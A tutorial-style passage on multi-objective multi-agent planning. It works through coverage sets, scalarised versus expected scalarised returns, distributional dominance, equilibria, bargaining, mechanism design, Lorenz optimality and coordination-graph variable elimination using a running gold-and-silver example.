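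Some users won't accept a lottery. Röpke notes that people often prefer deterministic policies because they are safer, are easier to interpret or make it easier to hold someone accountable. If the mint's supplier must commit to one joint action, DDB is again the best choice and the planner needs the full PCS.

### A coin that every member can see

A team can carry out a mixture only if its members act on the same toss of the coin. With one fair coin that everybody sees, an equal mixture of DDD and BBB averages (5.5, 4.5). If each of the three members tosses a separate coin, all eight joint actions are equally likely, and the average is

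(26/8, 28/8) = (3.25, 3.5)

This is worse than DDB on both metals. The members play DDD or BBB only a quarter of the time, and otherwise they combine parts of different plans.

Roijers and colleagues define a randomised strategy as a probability for each joint action. This definition assumes shared randomness, because it lets the team put half the probability on DDD and half on BBB. In the general model in their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues instead give each agent its own policy with its own probabilities, and nothing links one agent's draw to another's. They suggest that teams with a shared reward and a shared utility function could use mixture policies. This works only if every member draws the same policy in each run.

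To arrange this, the members can start identical random number generators from the same number, or a dispatcher can draw the plan each morning and tell each driver where to go. Game theorists study a similar device in correlated equilibria, where each player receives a recommended action through a central signal. A driver who receives such a recommendation doesn't need to know the whole plan. When only the long-run average matters, the team can also follow a timetable. Repeating three days of DDD and five of BBB gives the jeweller's 5.125 of each metal without any randomness.

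If the members can only randomise separately, the CCS is no longer enough. The jeweller's best option is for agent 2 to play D and agent 3 to play B every time, while agent 1 plays D with probability 3/4. The team then averages

0.75 × (5, 4) + 0.25 × (2, 5) = (4.25, 4.25)

This is better than the 4 that the jeweller gets from the best single joint action, but worse than the 5.125 available with shared randomness. The mint gains nothing from independent randomisation. Apart from DDB, no independently randomised joint policy yields at least 5 gold and at least 4 silver.

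The jeweller's policy also uses BDB, which yields (2, 5). BBB dominates BDB, so a planner who had already discarded every joint action outside the PCS would miss the jeweller's policy. The planner must therefore compare the randomised joint policies themselves, and there may be infinitely many on the front. A common approach, which Röpke describes, is to accept a finite set that comes within a chosen tolerance of every point on the front.

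### When each run counts separately

Mixtures lose their advantage under ESR. If the mint checks each delivery instead of the yearly average, the lottery that was best under SER earns 2 on days when the team plays DDD and 0 on days when it plays BBB.

| Joint policy | Average (gold, silver) | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | (7, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| DDB | (5, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| BBB | (4, 7) | 0 | 0 |
| DDD with probability 1/3, BBB with 2/3 | (5, 5.33) | 5.33 | 0.67 |

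Under ESR the expected utility of a mixture is just the average of the expected utilities of its parts:

E[u(G) | mixture] = p E[u(G) | π₁] + (1 − p) E[u(G) | π₂]

Under ESR, the expected utility of a mixture of complete joint policies is a weighted average of their expected utilities, so it can't exceed that of the best policy in the mixture. The team therefore gains nothing by using a shared coin flip to choose a joint policy, and DDB returns to the set. In the gold and silver problem, each joint action always yields the same amounts, so the PCS {DDD, DDB, BBB} is also a coverage set under ESR for every nondecreasing utility function.

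### When results are uncertain

In most practical problems, a joint policy's return varies from run to run, so the Pareto front of average returns can leave out the policy that an ESR user wants.

Röpke illustrates this with a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment A is equally likely to give (1, 0) or (0, 1), for an average of (0.5, 0.5). Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). The patient's utility is always 0 under A and 0.2025 under B. A planner who compares averages would still discard B, because A has the better average on both objectives.

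Users who like extreme results can also want a policy with a worse average. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which utility is the sum of the squares of the two rewards. One lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability and averages (3, 3). The other gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1, and averages (1.9, 2.9). The first is better under SER, with a utility of 18 against 12.02, but the second is better under ESR, with an expected utility of 19.4 against 19.

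In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues could define a coverage set under ESR but knew of no research that had constructed one, even approximately. Hayes and colleagues made the first proposal the following year. Their method compares whole distributions of returns, using the function

F_π(v) = the probability that the return of π is at most v on every objective

A low value of F is good because it means poor results are unlikely. A joint policy π ESR-dominates π′ if F_π(v) ≤ F_π′(v) for every v, with strict inequality for at least one v. The ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates. Both of the patient's treatments belong to it. A doesn't ESR-dominate B, because only A ever scores 0 on an objective. B doesn't ESR-dominate A, because only B ever scores as low as 0.45 on both objectives at once.

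Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues extended the ESR set to teams in *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022). They computed sets of joint actions for simulated wind farms, and chose ESR because a wind farm must obey its contracts and grid rules at all times, whatever its average performance.

### Where the comparison of distributions fails

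ESR dominance has a gap when there are two or more objectives. Two plans from a proof by Röpke illustrate it, with outcomes read as amounts of gold and silver. Plan X yields (2, 4) with probability 2/3 and (4, 2) with probability 1/3. Plan Y yields (2, 2), (2, 4) or (4, 4), each with probability 1/3.

| Probability of getting at most | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gold and 2 silver | 0 | 1/3 |
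| 2 gold and 4 silver | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 gold and 2 silver | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 gold and 4 silver | 1 | 1 |

X is never worse by this measure and is better in the first row, so X ESR-dominates Y. Yet a jeweller who must use each day's metal that day prefers Y, because X always gives 2 usable units, while Y gives 2, 2 or 4, an average of 2.67. An ESR set computed from these two plans would contain only X.

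The two plans have the same distribution of gold and the same distribution of silver, and differ only in how they combine the two. X tends to produce one metal or the other, while Y sometimes produces plenty of both, which is what the jeweller needs. This reversal couldn't happen if the amounts of gold and silver were independent under both plans. A plan that ESR-dominated another would then be at least as good on each metal separately, and so at least as good for every user whose utility never falls when the amount of either metal rises. But Röpke points out that objectives are rarely independent in practice.

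A stricter test closes the gap. A set of outcomes is an upper set if, for each outcome it contains, it also contains every outcome that is at least as good on all objectives. Under the stricter test, X dominates Y only if, for every upper set, X is at least as likely as Y to produce an outcome in it. Here X fails, because it never yields at least 4 of both metals and Y does so a third of the time. A policy that passes the test has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that never falls when an objective improves, since the outcomes that give a user at least a given level of utility always form an upper set. However, the test requires checking a great many upper sets. Röpke uses the weaker comparison because it is much easier to compute and leaves fewer policies.

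### The distributional undominated sets

In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023), Röpke and colleagues proposed another pair of solution sets. They start from a condition called distributional dominance. For π to dominate π′ in this sense, two things must hold:

- F_π(v) ≤ F_π′(v) for every v.
- On at least one objective taken alone, π has a strictly better distribution than π′.

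The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy dominates in this way. Because of the second condition, X no longer dominates Y, and the DUS keeps both plans. Distributional dominance implies ESR dominance, so the DUS includes the whole ESR set.

The DUS also includes the whole Pareto front of the averages. If one policy distributionally dominates another, its average is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so a policy excluded from the DUS can't be on the front. This makes the DUS useful when the planner doesn't yet know whether the user will care about averages or single runs. Röpke recommends learning this large set first and pruning it once the planner knows more about the user.

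The second, smaller set is the convex distributional undominated set (CDUS), which leaves out every policy that some mixture of policies distributionally dominates. This resembles the step from a PCS to a CCS, but it doesn't require the team to carry out a mixture. Röpke proves that if a mixture dominates a policy, each user in a certain class will prefer at least one part of the mixture to that policy. The team can play that part every time, so its members don't need a shared random signal.

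The sets are related as follows:

CH ⊆ PF ⊆ DUS

CH ⊆ CDUS ⊆ DUS

Neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS always contains the other. Röpke shows this with four policies:

| Policy | Possible returns | Average | On the Pareto front | In the CDUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) always | (5, 1) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | (1, 5) always | (1, 5) | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | (1, 3) or (3, 1), equally likely | (2, 2) | Yes | No |
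| 4 | (1, 10) with probability 0.49, (1, 0) with 0.51 | (1, 4.9) | No | Yes |

An equal mixture of policies 1 and 2 dominates policy 3, so policy 3 is not in the CDUS. A user who cares about averages might still need policy 3 if the team can't randomise. Policy 2 has a better average than policy 4, but only policy 4 can yield 10 on the second objective. A user who cares about single runs may want to take that chance.

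### What remains hard

The guarantees for the DUS and the CDUS cover only some users. Röpke proves them for two objectives and for utility functions that strictly increase and satisfy

∂²u / ∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0

This condition means that extra gold is worth no more when silver is plentiful than when it is scarce. It fits a company that sells both metals at fixed prices and gains less from each extra coin on days when revenue is already high. It doesn't fit the jeweller or the mint, for whom the two metals are more valuable together.

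The DUS can leave out the jeweller's best plan. If plan X yields (2.1, 4) instead of (2, 4), its distribution of gold is strictly better than Y's, so X distributionally dominates Y. But X gives the jeweller only 2.07 usable units on average, less than the 2.67 from Y.

Röpke's case study has the same limitation. In one randomly generated problem, a user whose utility was the product of the two objectives got 49.59 from the best policy in the DUS and 34.87 from the best policy on the Pareto front. A user with the jeweller's utility function got 6.49 instead of 5.37. But neither function satisfies the condition, so the theorems don't guarantee that the DUS contains the best policy for similar users.

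The sets can also be very large. Röpke computed them for five random problems of each of three sizes, all with a single agent:

| Problem size | Average policies in the DUS | Share also in the CDUS | Share also on the Pareto front | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, up to 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 1 minute 21 seconds |
| 10 states, 3 actions, up to 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
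| 15 states, 4 actions, up to 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 17 hours 1 minute |

The counts are approximate because the method rounded the distributions and discarded some similar ones to save memory. Still, a person couldn't easily choose among 639 policies, and pruning to the CDUS removes only about half of the policies in the largest problems. The problem is worse for teams, since ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions, while Röpke's largest problems have only four actions.

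### From assumptions to the required set

The table lists the set a planner needs under each combination of assumptions. It leaves out assumptions about fairness between members, which lead to other sets, such as the Lorenz optimal set.

| What the planner knows about utility | Criterion | Randomisation and results | Set to compute | In the gold and silver problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SER or ESR | Any | CCS | DDD, BBB |
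| Never falls when an objective rises | SER | No randomisation | PCS | DDD, DDB, BBB |
| Never falls | SER | Shared randomness | CCS, mixed as needed | DDD, BBB and a common lottery |
| Never falls | SER | Separate randomisation only | PCS of all independently randomised joint policies | Infinitely many, including DDB |
| Never falls | ESR | Each joint policy always gives the same return | PCS | DDD, DDB, BBB |
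| Strictly increases, with two objectives that are worth no more together than apart | ESR | Returns vary | CDUS | Does not arise |
| As in the row above, but the criterion is also unknown | SER or ESR | Returns vary, no randomisation | DUS | Does not arise |
| Never falls | ESR | Returns vary | Policies that survive the upper-set test | Does not arise |

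## When members value the shared reward differently

All the sets described so far are for teams with a single utility function, even if nobody yet knows which one. Some groups, like the friends choosing a holiday, have a team reward with individual utility, meaning that members share the results but each has their own utility function.

Suppose that in the gold and silver problem, agent 1 puts a weight of 0.9 on gold and 0.1 on silver, while agents 2 and 3 put 0.1 on gold and 0.9 on silver.

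| Joint action | Value vector | Utility for agent 1 | Utility for agents 2 and 3 | Who gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | (7, 2) | 6.5 | 2.5 | Agent 3 |
| DDB | (5, 4) | 4.9 | 4.1 | Nobody |
| DBD | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Any agent |
| DBB | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| BDD | (4, 3) | 3.9 | 3.1 | Any agent |
| BDB | (2, 5) | 2.3 | 4.7 | Agents 1 and 2 |
| BBD | (3, 6) | 3.3 | 5.7 | Agent 3 |
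| BBB | (4, 7) | 4.3 | 6.7 | Nobody |

The only deterministic Nash equilibria are DDB and BBB. At DDB, agent 1 would fall from 4.9 to 2.3 by switching, agent 2 from 4.1 to 1, and agent 3 from 4.1 to 2.5. At BBB, agent 1 would fall from 4.3 to 1, agent 2 from 6.7 to 4.7, and agent 3 from 6.7 to 5.7.

DDD is in the convex coverage set (CCS) but isn't stable, because agent 3 can raise its own utility from 2.5 to 4.1 by switching to B. That switch leads to DDB, which is stable but lies outside the CCS. Agent 3 does better with B than with D whatever the other two do.

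The two equilibria create a further problem because agent 1 prefers DDB and the others prefer BBB. If each agent plays its part of the equilibrium it likes best, the result is DBB, which is worth 1 to everybody. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that an agent might disrupt a stable outcome out of spite, to improve its bargaining position the next time the group has to choose. If agent 1 did this by playing D while the others played B, it would lose 3.3 units of utility a day, but each of the others would lose 5.7.

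### Negotiating over a coverage set

A coverage set can still help such a group. Rădulescu and colleagues propose computing one and then having the agents negotiate which of its policies to use, provided that all the agents agree, preferably by contract, to carry out only potentially optimal policies.

Because the reward is shared, the agents agree on which policies are dominated, however much they disagree about the value of gold. The group can therefore discard those policies before bargaining.

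If the agents can also use a shared random signal, all three can do better than at DDB. Suppose they toss a coin that everyone can see, and play DDD on heads and BBB on tails. Agent 1 gets (6.5 + 4.3) / 2 = 5.4 on average, and each of the others gets (2.5 + 6.7) / 2 = 4.6. At DDB, agent 1 gets 4.9 and each of the others gets 4.1.

The coin doesn't have to be fair. If p is the probability of DDD, the average utilities are:

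Agent 1: 4.3 + 2.2p

Agents 2 and 3: 6.7 − 4.2p

Every agent does better than at DDB when p is between 3/11 and 13/21 (roughly 27% and 62%). Agent 1 wants p at the top of this range, and the others want it at the bottom.

Whether the coin is attractive depends on what happens if the talks fail. Agents 2 and 3 get 6.7 from BBB, so if they expect the group to play BBB without an agreement, they will reject any lottery that includes DDD. The coverage set shows what the agents could agree on, but it doesn't determine who has the stronger bargaining position.

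A CCS is enough for this negotiation only if lotteries are possible. Suppose they aren't, and agent 1 refuses any joint action worth less than 4.5 to it, while the others refuse any worth less than 4 to them. DDB is then the only joint action all three will accept. The CCS contains each agent's favourite but may leave out the best compromise, so without lotteries the planner should give the agents a Pareto coverage set (PCS).

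### What the agreement needs to hold

No agent gains by breaking the agreement on days when the coin selects BBB. On days when it selects DDD, only agent 3 can gain by deviating, earning 1.6 more if it plays B. The agreement therefore depends on making agent 3 play D on those days.

A contract could do this with a penalty worth more than 1.6 units of utility. The agents must sign it before the toss, since agents 2 and 3 would want to renegotiate after seeing heads. They also need a coin that nobody can influence and a way to detect cheating. In this problem they can detect cheating from the metals the group receives, which would be (5, 4) instead of (7, 2). If returns varied from run to run, a low gold return could also be due to chance.

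Repeated dealings can replace a contract. Suppose the agents meet every day and will play DDB forever if agent 3 cheats. Cheating gains agent 3 1.6 today but costs it 4.6 − 4.1 = 0.5 on every later day. With a discount factor γ, keeping the agreement is worthwhile if

0.5 × γ / (1 − γ) ≥ 1.6

The threat of switching to DDB deters cheating only if γ is at least about 0.76. An agent that cares less about the future will cheat the first time the coin comes up heads. The threat is credible because DDB is an equilibrium, so no agent will want to abandon it on its own once the group has switched.

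### When no equilibrium exists

If the agents can't make binding agreements, they might hope to settle into an equilibrium. In the gold and silver problem they can, but with non-linear utility and scalarised expected returns (SER) there may be no equilibrium at all. In their study of equilibria, Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game in which two agents always receive the same vector:

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
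|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Agent 1 plays M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Agent 1 plays R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1's utility is the sum of the squares of the two numbers, so it prefers a lopsided result. Agent 2 prefers a balanced one because its utility is their product.

To see why they never settle, let m₁ be the probability that agent 1 plays L minus the probability that it plays R, and define m₂ in the same way for agent 2. Both lie between −1 and 1. With m = m₁ + m₂, the average vector is (2 + m, 2 − m), which gives

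Agent 1: (2 + m)² + (2 − m)² = 8 + 2m²

Agent 2: (2 + m)(2 − m) = 4 − m²

Agent 2 can always make m equal to 0 by choosing m₂ = −m₁, and this is its only best reply. Agent 1 can always move m at least 1 away from 0 by playing L or R every time, and its best reply always does so. No equilibrium exists, because m would have to be both 0 and at least 1 away from 0.

Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), an equilibrium always exists. Each agent can apply its utility function to every cell of the table. This gives an ordinary game with one number per agent in each cell, and Nash proved that every finite game of that kind has an equilibrium. In this game, one equilibrium is for agent 2 to play M while agent 1 chooses L or R with equal probability.

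Röpke shows that an equilibrium under SER is guaranteed if every agent's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. A function is quasiconcave if an average of two vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two. Linear utility and the jeweller's utility both meet the condition. The sum of squares doesn't, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 while their average, (2, 2), is worth 8. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Röpke describes general results as elusive because each agent's utility depends on what the others do.

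Commitment can also restore stability. Röpke considers agents that each pick a strategy at random and then keep to it for a whole period, as bidders might when they submit it to an automated auctioneer. An equilibrium of this kind always exists if the utility functions are continuous. In the game above, agent 1 can toss a coin once to decide whether to play L or R all month, while agent 2 plays M. Agent 2 can't balance the month's average because it doesn't know how the coin landed.

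### Building one utility function from many

A planner can try to combine the agents' interests into one utility function instead of waiting for them to reach a stable outcome. For agents with linear utility, Rădulescu and colleagues suggest estimating each agent's weights and using the average as a default compromise. The three agents' average weight on gold is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. This is below 5/8, so the compromise is BBB.

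A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a reason to add up utilities in this way. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi started from three premises:

1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
2. The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

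It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

If the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and none oppose, the weights can all be positive. The theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

When each member has linear utility with a weight vector wᵢ, the group's utility is linear too:

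U(v) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ) · v

A CCS therefore contains a best joint policy for every way of weighting the members. The planner can compute the CCS before anyone has decided how much each member's interests should count. If a is agent 1's share of the total weight, the group's weight on gold is 0.1 + 0.8a. DDD is best when a is above about 66%, and BBB is best below that.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying agent 1's utility function by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but adding the utilities with equal weights would then give agent 1 ten twelfths of the total weight, and the group would choose DDD instead of BBB. To justify a particular set of weights, we need a way to compare one member's gains with another's. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a related objection, that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent preferences over lotteries and need not measure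 wellbeing, so their sum may not measure total wellbeing.

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised another objection, which concerns the second premise. If agent 1's share is exactly 21/32, DDD and BBB have the same group utility, and so does a coin toss between them. Yet many people would think the coin toss better, because it gives everyone a chance of getting their preferred plan. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss violates the axioms, so Harsanyi's premises rule out this kind of fairness.

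The first premise also excludes some users who matter under SER. A jeweller with a storeroom prefers a mixture of DDD and BBB to either plan alone, and this preference violates the axioms if we treat the mixture as a lottery over complete plans. The theorem fits linear utility and ESR better.

Even a well-chosen group utility function doesn't give the members a reason to maximise it. If the weights favour DDD, agent 3 will still want to play B.

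### Paying members to tell the truth

Averaging weights also gives agents a reason to lie about them. Suppose the agents' true weights on gold are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the group plays BBB. If agent 1 claims to care only about gold, the average rises to about 0.63 and the group plays DDD, which raises agent 1's true utility from 4.3 to 6.5.

Mechanism design uses payments intended to make honesty the best strategy. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a public tender for road maintenance in which the authority wants to keep both costs and traffic delays low. The contractors know their own costs, but the authority doesn't.

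A simplified example shows how payments can help. Contractor A can work only in June, at a cost of 5. Contractor B can work in June for 5 or in September for 7. If both work in June, the total cost is 10 and the delay is 8. If B waits until September, the total cost is 12 and the delay is 3. Let λ be the price the authority puts on a unit of delay. It is better for B to work in June if λ is below 0.4 and in September if it is above.

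The authority picks the plan with the lowest total of reported costs and priced delay. It then pays each contractor a fixed amount F, minus the other contractor's reported cost, minus λ times the delay. After subtracting its own cost, a contractor's profit is

F − (own cost + the other's reported cost + λ × delay)

Each contractor therefore wants to minimise the same total as the authority. With λ = 1, if the contractors report honestly, the authority chooses the September plan and B's profit is F − 15. If B overstates its September cost as 11, the authority chooses June and B's profit falls to F − 18.

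Since honesty is the best strategy at any fixed λ, the authority can treat the contractors as a cooperative team. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, it can compute a CCS from their reports, then choose the weights once it can see how much more each reduction in delay would cost.

The payments make honesty worthwhile when the contractors' reports don't influence λ. But if the authority lowers λ because reducing delays looks expensive, a contractor may gain by exaggerating its costs. To rely on the guarantee, the authority should choose λ using information that the contractors can't manipulate.

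Rădulescu and colleagues name two other limits. First, the planner typically needs optimal or nearly optimal policies. If it misses good plans, a contractor might profit from a false report that happens to lead the planner to a better one. Second, the agents must be able to state their preferences exactly. A contractor can probably do this with costs, but the friends choosing a holiday may not know how many hours of sun a museum is worth to them.

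Truthful mechanisms exist for some non-linear preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues report that Grandoni and colleagues designed such mechanisms for agents that want as much as possible of one objective, provided that the other objectives reach minimum levels.

### Fairness and Lorenz optimal sets

If the members agree that fairer results are better, they can narrow the coverage set to the Lorenz optimal set before they negotiate. This applies when each objective represents one member's interests. Using the Lorenz optimal set assumes that members care at least somewhat about one another, and that a more equal division is better if the total stays the same.

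To compare two vectors, we sort each from smallest to largest and take running totals. For example, (6, 2) becomes (2, 8), and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals Pareto-dominate the other's, so (5, 3) Lorenz-dominates (6, 2). A transfer from a better-off member to a worse-off one always improves the vector in this sense, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

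We can apply the test to the gold and silver problem by treating the three agents' utilities as three objectives:

| Joint policy | Utilities of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| DDD | (6.5, 2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 5, 11.5) |
| DDB | (4.9, 4.1, 4.1) | (4.1, 8.2, 13.1) |
| BBB | (4.3, 6.7, 6.7) | (4.3, 11, 17.7) |
| DDD half the time, otherwise BBB | (5.4, 4.6, 4.6) | (4.6, 9.2, 14.6) |
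| DDD 3/8 of the time, otherwise BBB | (5.125, 5.125, 5.125) | (5.125, 10.25, 15.375) |

BBB Lorenz-dominates every other joint action, so a group that can't use lotteries has nothing left to negotiate. If the group can use lotteries, selecting DDD with probability 3/8 Lorenz-dominates the fair coin. This is because it yields equal amounts of gold and silver, so it is worth the same to every member, whatever their weights. The members can still negotiate over probabilities of DDD from 0 to 3/8. Within this range, a higher probability helps agent 1, who is worst off, but reduces the total.

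The comparison requires utilities in comparable units, as Harsanyi's sum does. Rădulescu and colleagues say that members must also be able to rely on one another to follow the chosen policy, either because of a contract or because the group would exclude from future decisions anyone who broke the agreement. In 2020 they knew of no research on Lorenz optimality under ESR.

### When members can leave

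So far the group has been fixed, but in many settings the members choose whom to work with. In *Multi-criteria Coalition Formation Games*, Igarashi and Roijers (2017) studied agents that split into coalitions, where every member of a coalition receives the same reward vector. They looked for two kinds of stable division. A division is core stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming their own coalition, and individually stable if no agent wants to move to another coalition that would accept it.

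If all the agents have the same utility function, a core stable division always exists. The coalition with the highest utility forms first, and none of its members can do better elsewhere. The remaining agents then form the best coalition they can, and so on.

Igarashi and Roijers proved that stability can fail when the weights differ even slightly. This can happen with only two objectives and linear utility. An example with three agents, whose weights on gold are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, shows how.

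| Coalition | Reward vector | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | (0, 10) | 6 | 5 | |
| Agents 2 and 3 | (5, 6) | | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | (10, 0) | 4 | | 6 |
| Any agent alone | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If agents 1 and 2 work together, agent 2 would rather join agent 3, who is alone and glad to accept. Agent 3 then leaves for agent 1, and agent 1 leaves for agent 2, which restores the first pair. If all three work alone, any two would rather pair up, and if all three work together, each would rather leave. So no division is stable in either sense.

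The weights can be much closer together. If they are 0.5 − ε, 0.5 and 0.5 + ε for some small positive ε, replacing (5, 6) with (5, 5 + 10ε) produces the same cycle.

This matters for coverage sets because negotiating over a coverage set assumes a group that will sign a contract. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that if agents only pursue their own utility, they could keep changing partners and never sign. But the theorem shows only that such cases exist. They also report that when agents had linear utility, Igarashi and Roijers could often find individually stable coalitions by asking the agents about their preferences during the search.

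### Preparing for partners who won't negotiate

An agent that can't reach an agreement with its partners can still use a coverage set for its own decisions. If it can predict how they will behave, it can treat them as part of its environment and compute a set that contains a best response for every utility function its user might have.

Suppose agent 1 doesn't yet know its user's weights. If agent 2 plays D, agent 1 gets 3 more units of gold and 1 less of silver from D than from B, whatever agent 3 does. Agent 1 should then choose D if the weight on gold is above 1/4 and B if it is below, so its coverage set contains both actions. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 gets more of both metals from B, so its coverage set contains only B.

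Agent 1 needs a separate coverage set for each way its partners might behave. Here it needs only two, because agent 3's choice doesn't affect the comparison. Rădulescu and colleagues warn that the number of combinations of partner behaviors can quickly become unmanageable. An agent with nine partners, each with three possible behaviors, would need 3⁹ = 19,683 coverage sets. The approach is practical only when a few models describe the partners well.

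The quality of the sets also depends on how accurate the predictions are. If agent 1 expects agent 2 to play D and chooses D itself, but agent 2 plays B, everyone's utility is at most 1.

### When each agent has its own reward

Without a shared reward, the members may not even agree on which policies to discard. In Rădulescu and colleagues' commuting example, two commuters each choose between a taxi and a train, and they split the fare if both take the taxi. Each commuter's vector gives their own cost and travel time.

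| Commuter 1 | Commuter 2 | Reward for commuter 1 | Reward for commuter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Taxi | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
| Taxi | Train | (−20, −10) | (−5, −30) |
| Train | Taxi | (−5, −30) | (−20, −10) |
| Train | Train | (−5, −30) | (−5, −30) |

Suppose commuter 1 takes the train and commuter 2 takes a taxi alone. This is one of the cheapest outcomes for commuter 1, and it is optimal if money matters much more to them than time. For commuter 2, sharing a taxi dominates this outcome because it would take just as long and cost half as much. Commuter 2 would want to discard this joint policy, but commuter 1 might need it.

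The commuters could join their rewards into one vector with four entries and discard a joint policy only if another is at least as good for both of them in every entry and better in at least one. But ten agents with two objectives each would have a vector of 20 entries, and one policy will rarely dominate another across that many. The commuters would also still need a binding agreement, because one who cares mostly about money will take the train whatever the other wants. In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues called extending coverage sets to individual rewards an open question.

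Some recent work uses equilibria to address this problem. In a weighted Nash equilibrium, each agent applies its own linear weights and the agents play a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game. Röpke describes this as the strategic counterpart of the CCS. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) studies such equilibria in multi-step problems where each agent has its own reward vector. One example is a pair of neighbouring traffic lights, each of which balances traffic flow against fairness between its queues. The right balance changes between peak and off-peak hours.

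Lin and colleagues prove that every finite problem of this kind has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, the extension of Nash equilibrium to reward vectors. They also prove that these equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that arise when every agent gives each objective some positive weight. An ordinary method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find any of them, given the right weights.

Their second algorithm serves a similar purpose to a coverage set. The agents first explore the environment without using any information about preferences, and build a model of it. When the weights become known, the algorithm uses the model to compute a Nash equilibrium for them. With high probability, a single exploration phase is enough for every possible combination of weights.

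Unlike with a coverage set, the agents prepare a model in advance and must solve a new game for each combination of weights. Lin and colleagues assume they have an exact method for solving these games, so their guarantee covers the amount of exploration but not the computing time.

The guarantee is also weaker than optimality. It means only that no agent acting alone can improve all its objectives by more than a small amount. The guarantee still holds if an agent gets (0, 0) when it could have had (1, 0), because the second objective wouldn't improve.

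## Computing coverage sets exactly for large teams

Flattening is rarely a practical way to find a coverage set, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. In *Multi-Objective Variable Elimination for Collaborative Graphical Games*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2013) could not solve a mining problem with more than 15 agents in under 100 seconds by listing every joint action. If the agents are 110 vans that can each reach two mines, there are about 10³³ joint actions.

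Faster methods avoid the list by using the team's coordination graph.

### Coordination graphs and variable elimination

A coordination graph has a node for each agent and each local payoff table, and a line from each agent to every table that its action affects. In the gold and silver problem, the team reward is the sum of two tables:

u(a₁, a₂, a₃) = u¹(a₁, a₂) + u²(a₂, a₃)

Thirty agents in a chain like this need only 29 tables with four entries each. Those 116 vectors describe more than a billion totals.

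In the mining problem, each mine is a table that involves only the vans that can reach it. For wind farms, Hayes and colleagues link a turbine only to the turbines in its wake. They assume the wake extends no further than 1 kilometre from the turbine and 22.5 degrees from the wind direction.

Variable elimination finds the best joint action in such a graph when there is a single objective. It removes one agent at a time and records that agent's best reply to everything its neighbours might do. Suppose the mining company knows that gold has a weight of 0.75 and silver 0.25. Agent 3 shares a table only with agent 2, so its best reply depends only on agent 2:

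| Agent 2's action | Agent 3 plays D | Agent 3 plays B | Best reply of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.5 | 1.5 | D, worth 2.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | B, worth 1 |

The algorithm now replaces agent 3 and its table with the two numbers in the last column, and labels each with the reply that produces it. Agent 2 is next. Its utility is what it earns with agent 1 plus the recorded value of agent 3's reply:

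| Agent 1's action | Agent 2 plays D | Agent 2 plays B | Best reply of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3.25 + 2.5 = 5.75 | 0 + 1 = 1 | D, worth 5.75 |
| B | 1.25 + 2.5 = 3.75 | 3.75 + 1 = 4.75 | B, worth 4.75 |

Agent 1 then chooses D, and the labels give the rest of the joint action, DDD.

With three agents this saves almost nothing. In a chain of thirty, however, each elimination compares at most four combinations, so the whole computation needs fewer than 120 comparisons. In general, the cost is at most proportional to

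n × kᵇ

where n is the number of agents, k is the largest number of actions any agent has, and b is the induced width. The induced width is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has at the moment of its elimination, plus one for the agent itself.

*Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) points out that the induced width depends on the order of elimination. Suppose 29 drivers each share a table only with one dispatcher. If the algorithm removes the drivers first, each has one neighbour and the width is 2. If it removes the dispatcher first, it must record a best reply to every combination of the drivers' actions, which takes more than 500 million entries.

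### Keeping several replies instead of one

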